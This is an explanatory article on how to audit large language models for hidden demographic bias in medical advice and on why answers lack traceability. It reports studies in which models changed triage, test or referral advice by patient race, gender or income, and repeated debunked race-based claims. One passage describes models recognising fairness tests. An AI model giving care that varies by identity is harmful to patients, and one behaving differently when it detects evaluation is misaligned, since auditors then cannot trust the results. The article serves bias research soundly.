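# Hidden bias and missing traceability in medical answers from large language models

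## What do hidden bias and missing traceability mean in a medical answer?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Many people now ask them health questions, through general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and through tools that companies build for doctors. The answers can have two faults that careful reading will not reveal. Hidden bias is a systematic change in answers that is caused by a clinically irrelevant factor, such as the patient's race, and that does not show in any single answer. Missing traceability means that a reader cannot determine what evidence supports a claim, what led to the conclusion, or which system and inputs produced the text. The two faults make each other worse because hidden bias can be detected only with information from outside the answer, and without traceability that information may not be available.

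In an invented case, a doctor in a walk-in clinic types a short description of a patient into a chatbot and asks what should happen next. The patient is a 45-year-old white man who has had a tight ache in the middle of his chest since yesterday, when he carried boxes upstairs. He smokes, his blood pressure is slightly high, and the ache gets a little worse when he twists. The chatbot recommends that he go to the emergency department today for an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. It gives the smoking and the exertion as reasons.

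Suppose the doctor had typed "Black" instead of "white" and changed nothing else. This time the reply lists a strained chest muscle as the most likely cause and recommends rest, a painkiller and an appointment next week if the ache persists. It gives the lifting and twisting as reasons.

Both replies are fluent and rest on true facts from the case, and neither mentions race. Many doctors would disagree with the muscle-strain answer, but their disagreement would be about chest pain, because nothing on the screen would suggest that one word about the patient had changed the advice. A doctor treating this patient never sees the emergency answer, which came from a version of the case that gave a different race.

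### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train large language models on very large collections of text. According to *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, these models learn to predict which words go together, and researchers worried from the first public releases that the models would pick up biases from human writing.

The model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the choice in the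 chest-pain case came down to two tokens, "emergency" and "clinic", and "emergency" scored one point higher. The draw would give "emergency" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at temperatures close to zero.

This is why the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A bias can be a shift in the odds rather than a rule that sends Black patients home. For example, a model might recommend an ECG 73% of the time for white patients and 60% of the time for Black patients. Over a hundred patients in each group, about 13 fewer Black patients would be sent for an ECG. But any single answer could also have come from an unbiased model.

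Turning the temperature down doesn't fix this. With probabilities of 73% and 60%, a setting near zero would give both men the emergency answer every time, hiding the bias. In a slightly milder case, the probabilities might be 56% and 43%, and the model would then send every white patient to hospital and every Black patient home. These numbers are only an illustration, because real answers spread the decision over many tokens. Randomness alone might also make two answers to the chest-pain case differ, so before blaming the patient's race, a researcher has to measure how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. This rate is called the instability floor.

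Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. This is step-by-step text that might, for example, weigh the smoking against the twisting. The model generates both the trace and the answer one token at a time, computing each new token from all the text before it, so the final answer depends on the trace. Many providers show users only part of the trace. A trace reads much like a doctor's notes, but it can leave out something that influenced the answer.

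Developers can also give a model documents to answer from. This is retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a common version of it works in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents, for instance a hospital's guidelines, into passages of a few hundred words.
2. It builds an index by converting each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
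3. When the doctor asks about the man with chest pain, the software converts the question in the same way and fetches the handful of passages whose numbers lie closest to it.
4. It pastes those passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the prompt, often with citations.

With retrieval, a reader can know which passages were in the prompt, but not whether the answer depended on them. A cited passage may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Retrieval also leaves the word "Black" in the prompt, where it can still influence the answer.

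### When a difference counts as bias

Some differences between answers are medically justified. If the doctor changes the patient's age from 45 to 22, a heart attack becomes much less likely and the advice should change too. If the patient is a woman who may be pregnant, the possible causes and the choice of safe tests change. Age and sex are often relevant to a diagnosis, but race, which is a social category, rarely is. Where ancestry affects the risk of a disease, as with sickle cell disease, a doctor can usually test for the disease itself.

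The higher rate of high blood pressure among Black Americans doesn't justify the muscle-strain answer. The description already gives this man's blood pressure, and if that rate mattered here, it would be a reason to treat his case as more urgent, which the muscle-strain answer fails to do.

Research papers don't always distinguish bias from differences that have a good clinical reason. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and defined demographic bias as systematic variation in outputs based on characteristics such as gender, race or age. One finding it lists as age bias under that definition is that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, recommended urgent care more often to older people. This might be bias, but it might also be what a sensible doctor would do, since many emergencies are more common in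 old age. Counting differences can't show which it is. Someone has to judge whether there is a clinical reason for the changed detail to affect the advice, and whether that reason is strong enough to justify a change of that size.

Bias is also different from plain error. A model that diagnosed muscle strain in every patient with chest pain would be dangerous, but it would treat Black and white patients alike. A biased model can give answers that a doctor would accept when reading them one by one. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) blurs this distinction by citing, as an example of bias, a study in which Google's Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids. One of the two models may be giving bad advice, but this comparison does not show that any patient's identity changed the answers.

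One way to check for bias is to change the patient's identity and keep everything else the same. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggested testing the treatment recommendations that health professionals make online with two patient profiles that differ only in the name, one common among Chinese Americans and the other among African Americans. If the recommendations match, the name is not a source of bias. They warned that few aspects of something as complicated as ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so such experiments can understate discrimination.

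### What a clinician might want to trace

Source traceability means being able to establish what evidence backs a claim. The doctor reading the muscle-strain answer would ask which guideline the advice came from, and whether it really states that a 45-year-old smoker with this pain can wait a week.

Reasoning traceability concerns what drove the conclusion. The doctor would ask, "Why did the answer favor a muscle strain, and would it have been the same if I had typed 'white'?" The explanation in the answer mentions lifting and twisting, but both were also in the version of the case that produced the emergency answer, so they cannot account for the difference.

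Record traceability means being able to tell which system and which inputs produced an answer. It matters most when someone has to review the answer later. If the man has a heart attack on Thursday, the doctor or the hospital will ask which version of the model wrote Monday's answer, and what instructions and documents it had been given. The product's name is not enough to identify the version, because a company can change the model behind it within weeks.

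An answer can have one of these and lack the others. The muscle-strain answer might cite a sound guideline on chest-wall pain, and the emergency answer a sound one on heart attacks. Every citation would be correct, but the bias would remain. A full record would let an investigator rerun the case many times with one word changed, which could expose the bias but wouldn't explain where it came from.

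### A risk score in 2019 and four chatbots in 2023

Medical software had hidden bias before chatbots. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that scored patients so that health systems could offer extra care to the neediest. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, where patients automatically qualified for the extra-care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

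The disparity arose because the developers had used future health care costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Costs looked like a reasonable proxy, and the program predicted them well by some measures. But the US health system spends less on Black patients, who have less access to care, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fix, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off for extra help with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health closed. They calculated that this would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

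A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen any of this. The researchers found it because they had the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and data on the patients' later health. They called such access rare because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary.

Nobody outside the companies had that kind of access to the chatbots released a few years later. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions five times each, for 45 responses per model. Two physicians checked every response for debunked claims about race and found some from all four models. When asked about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, all four described differences that do not exist, but they correctly answered no when asked whether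 white people have larger brains.

A test that only compares answers to questions with and without race can miss bias that appears in both. Kidney function is usually estimated from a blood test, and older formulas adjusted the result for Black patients. The chatbots brought up race-based formulas whether or not the question mentioned race, so such a test could have missed the problem. It would have caught the problem with lung capacity, where race-based content appeared only when the question specified a Black man or woman. In one such response, GPT-4 put normal lung values for Black people 10–15% lower than for white people.

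With each model on its default settings, the false claims occasionally appeared in only some of the five runs, so Omiye and colleagues warned that a single run can miss a problem. They also could not tell why the models got some questions right and others wrong, because the companies had not disclosed enough about training. The study is small, and the companies have long since replaced those models. The bias it found is also easier to detect than the one in the chest-pain case, because a doctor who knows the current kidney guidance can spot an outdated formula by reading one answer.

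### How many people rely on these answers

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect their medical records, so details of a patient's identity may now reach the model without anyone typing them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a volunteer panel in the United States and classed 10.2% as mainly about health, more than for any other subject.

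In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is the decision in the chest-pain case. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In the same poll, 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false information in a chatbot's answers. Even a reader who can would not catch a hidden bias by checking whether each answer is true, since each may be defensible on its own.

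Many doctors also use AI. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors had at least one AI application in their practice, counting every kind of AI. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts awareness as well as use. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

The best count of the questions clinicians actually ask comes from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers them. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that clinicians sent it 270 million queries in that time. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. Diagnosis accounted for about 14% of all queries. *OpenEvidence* (2026),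 a French-language commentary on the study, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where doctors are least equipped to check the answers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

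## How can a test show that a patient's identity changed the answer?

A hidden bias doesn't show in any single answer, so researchers look for it by comparing answers. In a counterfactual audit, they give a model the same case twice, changing only one detail about the patient, such as race. For the man with chest pain, an auditor would send the "white" and "Black" versions many times, do the same with many other cases, and count how often the advice differs. The count is easy to misread because answers also vary between runs of the same prompt.

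### Building the pairs

An auditor first needs vignettes, short patient cases with a slot for the patient's identity. Young and Matthews (2026) wrote six for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of pain treatment. One described a 38-year-old with three hours of flank pain, vomiting and blood in the urine. They filled the slot with every combination of four races and two sexes and kept the other words the same. They asked for a pain score from 0 to 10, one of four classes of painkiller and a one-sentence reason, in a fixed format that software could score. No clinician had reviewed these cases, so a second study added 50 that a clinician had written for an older dataset.

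The researchers ran each version several times and compared every patient with a white man who had the same case and the same seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. Two runs with the same seed share some of their random variation, so this pairing can remove part of the noise. It only works if the company running the model uses the seed it is given, and some don't.

It is hard to change a patient's identity in a prompt while keeping everything else fixed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Instability Floors* that their early design mentioned English proficiency only for patients with limited English, so those prompts also differed in form. They corrected this by giving every patient either "full English" or "limited English". They also added three control versions. One repeats the prompt exactly, one changes an irrelevant detail such as eye color, and one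 inserts an invented nationality to check whether a rare word alone can change the answer. Race is a credible explanation only if changing it alters more answers than any of these controls does.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caught a similar mistake in a side experiment on job applications. Their schedule had happened to assign the Black names to weaker applications, so applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white names averaged 3.43. The gap looked like discrimination, but it vanished when they compared names on the same applications.

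Once the auditor has sound pairs, they compute the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the identity changes. Software has to be able to compare the answers, so auditors usually reduce each one to a yes or no, such as whether the model recommended an opioid.

### How often answers change on their own

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the instability floor of six models. Each model acted as an agent, working through a case in steps. It set the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, reassessed the patient, prescribed and wrote up the visit, making six yes-or-no decisions along the way. They released the testing software as FairMedAgent.

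They ran sixteen vignettes ten times each with identical prompts. Ten runs of a vignette make 45 pairs, so sixteen vignettes with six decisions each make 4,320 pairs. The main model, which the service identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%. This baseline was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, which may explain part of the higher rate.

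Most of the instability came from borderline decisions. For 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the result was the same in all ten runs.

Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, were at opposite ends of that range. A flip rate of 15% would be far above one model's floor and well below the other's, so an auditor can't use one model's floor to judge another, even if the two are similar in size.

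Setting the temperature to zero on the researchers' own machine removed the floor for three of four models and cut Phi-3 mini's from 23.8% to 2.7%. A model hosted by an outside company still changed its decisions in 2.3% of pairs. One known reason is that the scores used to choose each token can shift slightly with the hardware and with how the company groups incoming requests. Even where a zero temperature removes the floor, it can exaggerate or hide a bias, as in the chest-pain case, so the audit should use the hospital's temperature setting.

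A small pilot for the same project shows why the floor matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four vignettes once per version. Changing the patient from a white man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 decisions, but simply repeating the reference prompt flipped 5 of 24. They later found that one step of the reference prompt had different wording, which invalidated both counts, and they drew no conclusion about bias.

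### Why a flip rate near the floor doesn't prove fairness

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not measure bias in a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose the model recommends an opioid with probability p for one version of a patient and q for the other. If the auditor draws one independent answer from each, the answers can differ in two ways: yes then no, or no then yes. So

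expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two runs of the first version alone differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor. The floor of the second is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting that average from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)².

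If the model recommends a drug with probability p = 0.3 for one kind of patient and q = 0.4 for the other, the floors, which are the flip rates from repeating the same prompt, are 0.42 and 0.48. Their average is 0.45. Changing the patient's identity gives an expected flip rate of 0.46, so the real effect adds only 0.01, even though ten more patients per hundred would get the drug in the second group than in the first.

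The flip rate can even be lower than the floor. An auditor who measured the floor only on the version with probability 0.4 would get 0.48, which is higher than the flip rate of 0.46. The model's answers would then seem to change less often between identities than between repeated runs of the same version, even though the two versions' probabilities differ by ten percentage points.

### Testing the direction

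A flip rate also leaves out the most useful information, which is who got the drug when the answers differed. McNemar's test ignores pairs with matching answers and compares how often each identity got the drug in the rest. If identity has no effect, either patient in a differing pair is equally likely to be the one who got it.

With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, an audit of 100 cases would produce about 46 differing pairs, split 28 to 18. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence. With 400 cases, the flip rate would still be 46%, but the split would be about 112 to 72, and a fair coin would give one at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

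Audits therefore need many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a model whose probability of acting rose by ten percentage points for one group in every case. McNemar's test detected this less than 1% of the time with 16 vignettes, 44% of the time with 100 and 94% of the time with 300.

The test can miss bias that runs in opposite directions across cases. A model might give Black patients more opioids for one condition and fewer for another, and the two effects would cancel. When the simulated shift went up in half the cases and down in the other half, the test detected it only 5% of the time with 300 vignettes. To find such a pattern, the auditor must run both versions of each case many times and estimate the two probabilities for each case.

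### Many comparisons, and what a null result means

Auditors usually test several identities or models. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study. At the usual 5% threshold, unbiased models could be expected to produce about 69 false alarms.

They corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. Within each group of seven comparisons, they used the Holm procedure, which requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Across the whole study, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but is designed to keep their expected share of reported findings below 5%.

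Repeating the same few cases doesn't make up for having so few. Young and Matthews's case-level test calculates how often randomly reversing the sign of each case's difference would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. Six cases allow only 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is too large to pass the Holm threshold, however biased the model was, so most of the evidence had to come from the 50 additional cases.

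Auditors who find no difference should also report the smallest difference they were likely to detect. Young and Matthews calculated the smallest average difference they had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.80 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of independent pairs. In an invented example with 30 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.4, that difference is about 20 percentage points. An audit of that size could find no difference even if the bias were large.

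An equivalence test gives a firmer answer, because the auditor first decides how large a difference between two groups would be too small to matter, and concludes that they get equivalent treatment only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. Choosing the margin is a clinical judgment, and a wide one makes a model look fair. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point on the ten-point pain scale and also reported how the result changed with narrower margins.

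Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding biases of known size to their data. When they added a gap of 0.50 places to a ranking of emergency patients, the analysis estimated it at 0.48. It estimated a gap of 0.25 at 0.19. For a gap of 0.10, the estimate was close but too uncertain to rule out zero. This check is useful because it shows how large a bias must be for the audit to detect it.

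### Stating the patient's race, or implying it

The auditor also has to decide how the prompt conveys identity. The simplest cue is a label such as "a Black woman", but the label may trigger extra caution in a model trained to be careful about race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named the race, but made negative judgments when only dialect implied it.

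Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared demographic cues directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for health, salary or legal advice. A typical health prompt described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers signaled race with a stated label, a first name, an earlier conversation or a rewrite in African American English.

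The choice of cue used to signal a patient's race mattered more than the choice of race. For each prompt, the study measured how far a cue moved the answer from the answer with no cue. These shifts had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and white versions of the same cue, compared with 0.66 between different cues for the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues clearly showed racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time, though the majority isn't necessarily right.

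Part of the explanation is that a model may not infer race from the cue it is given. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" from a stated label 99% of the time, but from names associated with Black Americans only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. If an audit uses names and finds no bias, the model may never have associated the patient with any race.

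Identity cues can also change other features of a request, as dialect does with grammar and reading level. One model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three, so the wording itself probably caused them. The comparison is also uneven, because the "white" version was ordinary standard English with no cue. A patient who gets worse advice because of how she writes is harmed whether the model responds to her wording or to her inferred race, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each case.

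Names have a similar problem, since they suggest social class as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and triage, therefore calls its names a deliberately coarse proxy. An auditor who uses only one name per group can't tell an effect of race from one of that particular name. Young and Matthews used two names per group on their own cases and ten on the older dataset. Vohra and Ravikiran used five pairs of names for each combination of race and gender. They repeated the analysis leaving out one pair at a time, and the results barely changed.

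Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that patients might really produce and reporting the result for each one instead of a single average. That seems right for medicine, where a model's input may include a race field in a record, a surname in a referral letter or a patient's own way of writing.

### Rating one patient or ranking several

The form of the question can also change the result of a bias test. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If that held in medicine, a hospital could approve a model based on how it rates patients one at a time, then use it to rank a waiting list, where it might penalize some minority patients.

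Vohra and Ravikiran tested this with 40,726 requests to five models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They did not find the reversal in any of the three areas. This is only partly reassuring for triage, because their ranking test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.23 places or more, which is over three times the largest ranking gap in the charity study.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the usual way of setting up a ranking can make it useless. When they gave the models four copies of one application with different names, the models ranked them all equal every time. The same happened when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Asked what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie between otherwise identical applications doesn't show how the models rank patients who differ, as real patients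 do. So the researchers also built rankings in which the applications varied in quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list.

In those rankings, an application gained 0.11 places just from being listed first. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same scale, although the estimates were too uncertain to establish which effect was bigger. An auditor who always listed the white patient first could mistake the effect of listing order for racial bias.

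A yes-or-no format can also be wrong for the decision being tested. *AgentFairBench* asked models whether to escalate each emergency patient, and the clinician who reviewed its triage cases rejected three of the "clear no" labels. Triage sets the order in which patients are seen and doesn't turn anyone away, so "no" wasn't a natural answer to the question.

### Comparing rates between groups

Some audits compare rates for whole groups instead of counting flips. There are two common measures:

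- The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of patients who get a given decision, whether or not they need it.
- The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those patients who should get it.

A hospital might run a model on 100 Black and 100 white patients with chest pain, of whom 40 Black and 20 white patients need a troponin test. If the model orders the test for 30 patients in each group, the parity gap is zero. But if those tested include all 20 white patients who need the test and only 30 of the 40 Black patients who do, the model has found 100% of the white patients in need and 75% of the Black ones, an equal opportunity gap of 25 percentage points.

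So parity can hide undertreatment when one group is sicker, and a gap can be a false alarm because unequal rates may be correct when needs differ. A paired audit avoids both problems because both groups have the same cases. The parity gap is then the signed difference between the two rates. In the opioid example it would be ten points, which is much easier to detect than the one point that the same bias adds to the flip rate. Opposing effects can still cancel and go undetected.

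Equal opportunity requires someone to decide who should have got the test, and that judgment can be biased. If need had been judged by past spending, the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have looked much fairer than it was. Equal opportunity also leaves out patients who don't need the treatment, so a model that gives unnecessary opioids to one group more than another could still have a gap of zero.

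Audits based on exam questions often compare accuracy instead. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka used fixed rules to change the gender, race or age in medical licensing questions about identifiable patients, which produced 4,659 items. Exam questions come with correct answers, so no one has to judge each reply. But accuracy stays the same if a model switches from one wrong answer to another when the patient's race changes. A flip rate computed on the chosen options would catch that switch.

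### Bias in open-ended answers

A comparison of matched patients only detects differences between their answers, so somebody has to read the answers to find a harmful idea that appears in both, such as the race-based kidney formulas that Omiye and colleagues found.

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, organized such reading on a large scale. They assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions, 4,619 in all, designed to provoke biased answers. Some contain a false premise about a group, some concern health disparities in the United States, and some ask about tropical diseases. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated the answers for six kinds of bias:

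- inaccuracy for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotyped language
- ignoring social causes of poor health
- accepting a biased premise
- withholding information or resources from some groups

A flip rate could detect some of these problems, such as withheld information, but it can't detect an unchallenged premise or a missing explanation if the flaw is the same for every patient.

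The EquityMedQA study tested only Google's Med-PaLM models, which are now old, so its rates are mainly useful for checking the method. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health searches, which suggests that the EquityMedQA questions provoked bias as intended. Some questions came in pairs that differed in a patient's identity or circumstances, and raters judged whether the ideal answers should differ before they judged the models' answers. This step accounts for clinically justified differences, which a flip rate counts together with all other changes in the answer.

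However, human raters often miss bias, so a low bias score from a panel may only reflect what the raters overlooked. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white people have different skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney calculators with a race adjustment. Agreement between raters ranged from modest to poor depending on the statistic, and members of the public reported more bias than either group of experts.

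### Word-association tests

Another method looks for stereotypes without asking for medical advice. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) traces it to the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which uses people's reaction times to estimate how strongly they connect pairs of words. In the version for language models, a prompt lists words and instructs the model to put one of two labels next to each. The test uses these pairings instead of reaction times.

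Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, used the labels "transgender" and "cisgender", the second meaning people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Their score for a category of words is

score = share of "transgender" pairings that are negative + share of "cisgender" pairings that are positive − 1.

Suppose a model gets five positive and five negative words. It assigns "transgender" to four of the negative words and one positive word, and "cisgender" to the rest. The score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model matched the stereotype perfectly, zero means no bias, and a negative score means the model favored the reverse of the stereotype.

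The seven models showed no bias when Hirsch and colleagues asked them directly, but most of their scores on this test were above zero. The test can therefore reveal a stereotype before anyone has thought of a medical decision it might affect. It can't establish whether any patient gets worse care, because choosing between two labels is very different from answering a medical question.

Hirsch and colleagues made the models choose which of two patients should get an appointment, and presented each pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position. The choices depended on the patients' identities in several specialties. When both patients also had equally urgent symptoms, the preferences shrank but did not disappear, so a test that supplies only identity probably overstates the bias that would occur with a full record.

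The score also depends on how the model runs. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning lowers some scores. A score or an instability floor measured under one setting may not apply to another.

### Generating test cases automatically

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right case. Rules like Ahmed and Sadka's can easily produce thousands of variations, but they change only details that someone has chosen in advance, and usually one at a time. An audit that changes age, sex and location separately could miss a bias that affects only older women from rural areas.

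In *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, Adiba and Beheshti (2025) use medical knowledge to search for such combinations. Their software turns a patient description into a knowledge graph, a network of simple facts such as "patient – has symptom – fever" and "patient – lives in – Johannesburg". A second language model then rewrites the case with different combinations of age, gender and location.

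The model under test lists the facts in the case, adds whatever it associates with them, and then chooses a diagnosis. In one example, a 66-year-old man from Johannesburg has a fever and a rash after visiting a safari park. The model adds that the park is in a rural area, connects this to diseases that ticks and insects spread, and arrives at tick bite fever or malaria. An auditor can inspect those added associations, which a flip rate would not capture. Adiba and Beheshti report that, across six models and three datasets, the method revealed more biased patterns than the alternatives they tried.

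A weakness of this approach is that a large share of the changed answers may be correct. A recent trip to a malaria area, as in the safari example, is a good reason to suspect malaria, and age changes the odds of many diseases. Adiba and Beheshti used both human judges and another language model to assess the answers, but a judging model may have the same stereotypes as the model it judges. A model that has to state its associations may also use some that would never have affected an ordinary answer, so a bias found this way still needs a plain paired audit to confirm it.

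## Which patients get different answers, and how strong is the evidence?

Paired audits have found that language models change their medical advice when a case describes the patient as a woman, as homeless, as gay or transgender, or as having a high income. The evidence on race is mixed, and a large audit of pain treatment in November 2026 found no racial difference that remained significant after correction across the whole study. Almost all the evidence comes from written test cases, which can show that a model responds to a patient's identity but provide little evidence about whether patients have been harmed.

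### A thousand emergency cases in 32 versions

Mahmud Omar led the largest audit of emergency care, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social or demographic descriptions of the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

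The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for a reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income ones. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

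Most of these differences mean more care, not less as in the chest-pain example, but extra care can also do harm. A patient with a broken wrist could reasonably object to a psychiatric referral made because her record mentions a girlfriend.

The size of the differences is harder to judge, because a sixfold increase could mean a rise from 1% of patients to 6% or from 10% to 60%. Statistical significance doesn't help much, because 1.7 million outputs spread over 32 versions come to about 53,000 per version. In samples that large, a gap of one or two percentage points would pass the usual tests even if the outputs were divided among several questions. The mental health result is convincing mainly because the ratio is so large.

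### Men and women in triage

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether a patient's gender changes the level a model assigns. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records and invented a first name for each patient. They made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a name to match, keeping the race, age, complaint, vital signs and medications the same. Five models rated both versions at a temperature of zero.

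The study reports how often the two versions got different levels, and the ratio of changes against women to changes against men. The table below converts these figures into shares of all pairs. The last column shows how often the levels differed after the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Levels differed | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Net shift against women | Levels differed with identity removed |
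|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron's flip rate of 43.8% is striking but is weak evidence of bias, because the model's changes went against women nearly as often as against men. DeepSeek changed its answer about a quarter as often but had the largest bias, because its changes went against women more than twice as often as against men. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral, the split was close enough to even that chance could explain it.

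The last column also casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions. With the name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a case should be identical unless the complaint still contains a clue to gender, so any difference between the answers should come from the model's own instability. DeepSeek's answers still differed in 11.9% of pairs, almost the same share as with the identities included.

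Young and Matthews concluded that all five models responded to gender more than chance would explain, because all five exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance. But they directly measured the instability floor, which is how often answers change when the same case is repeated, only for Gemini, where the answer changed in 2 of 499 cases. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, a 5% threshold looks much too low. The comparison is imperfect because removing a patient's age can make a case more ambiguous and the answers less stable.

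DeepSeek still shows bias after accounting for this objection. Its changes split evenly between the two versions of each case when identities were removed, but 2.15 to 1 when they were included. Gender therefore did affect its answers, but a net shift of about 4 points describes the effect better than a flip rate of 12%.

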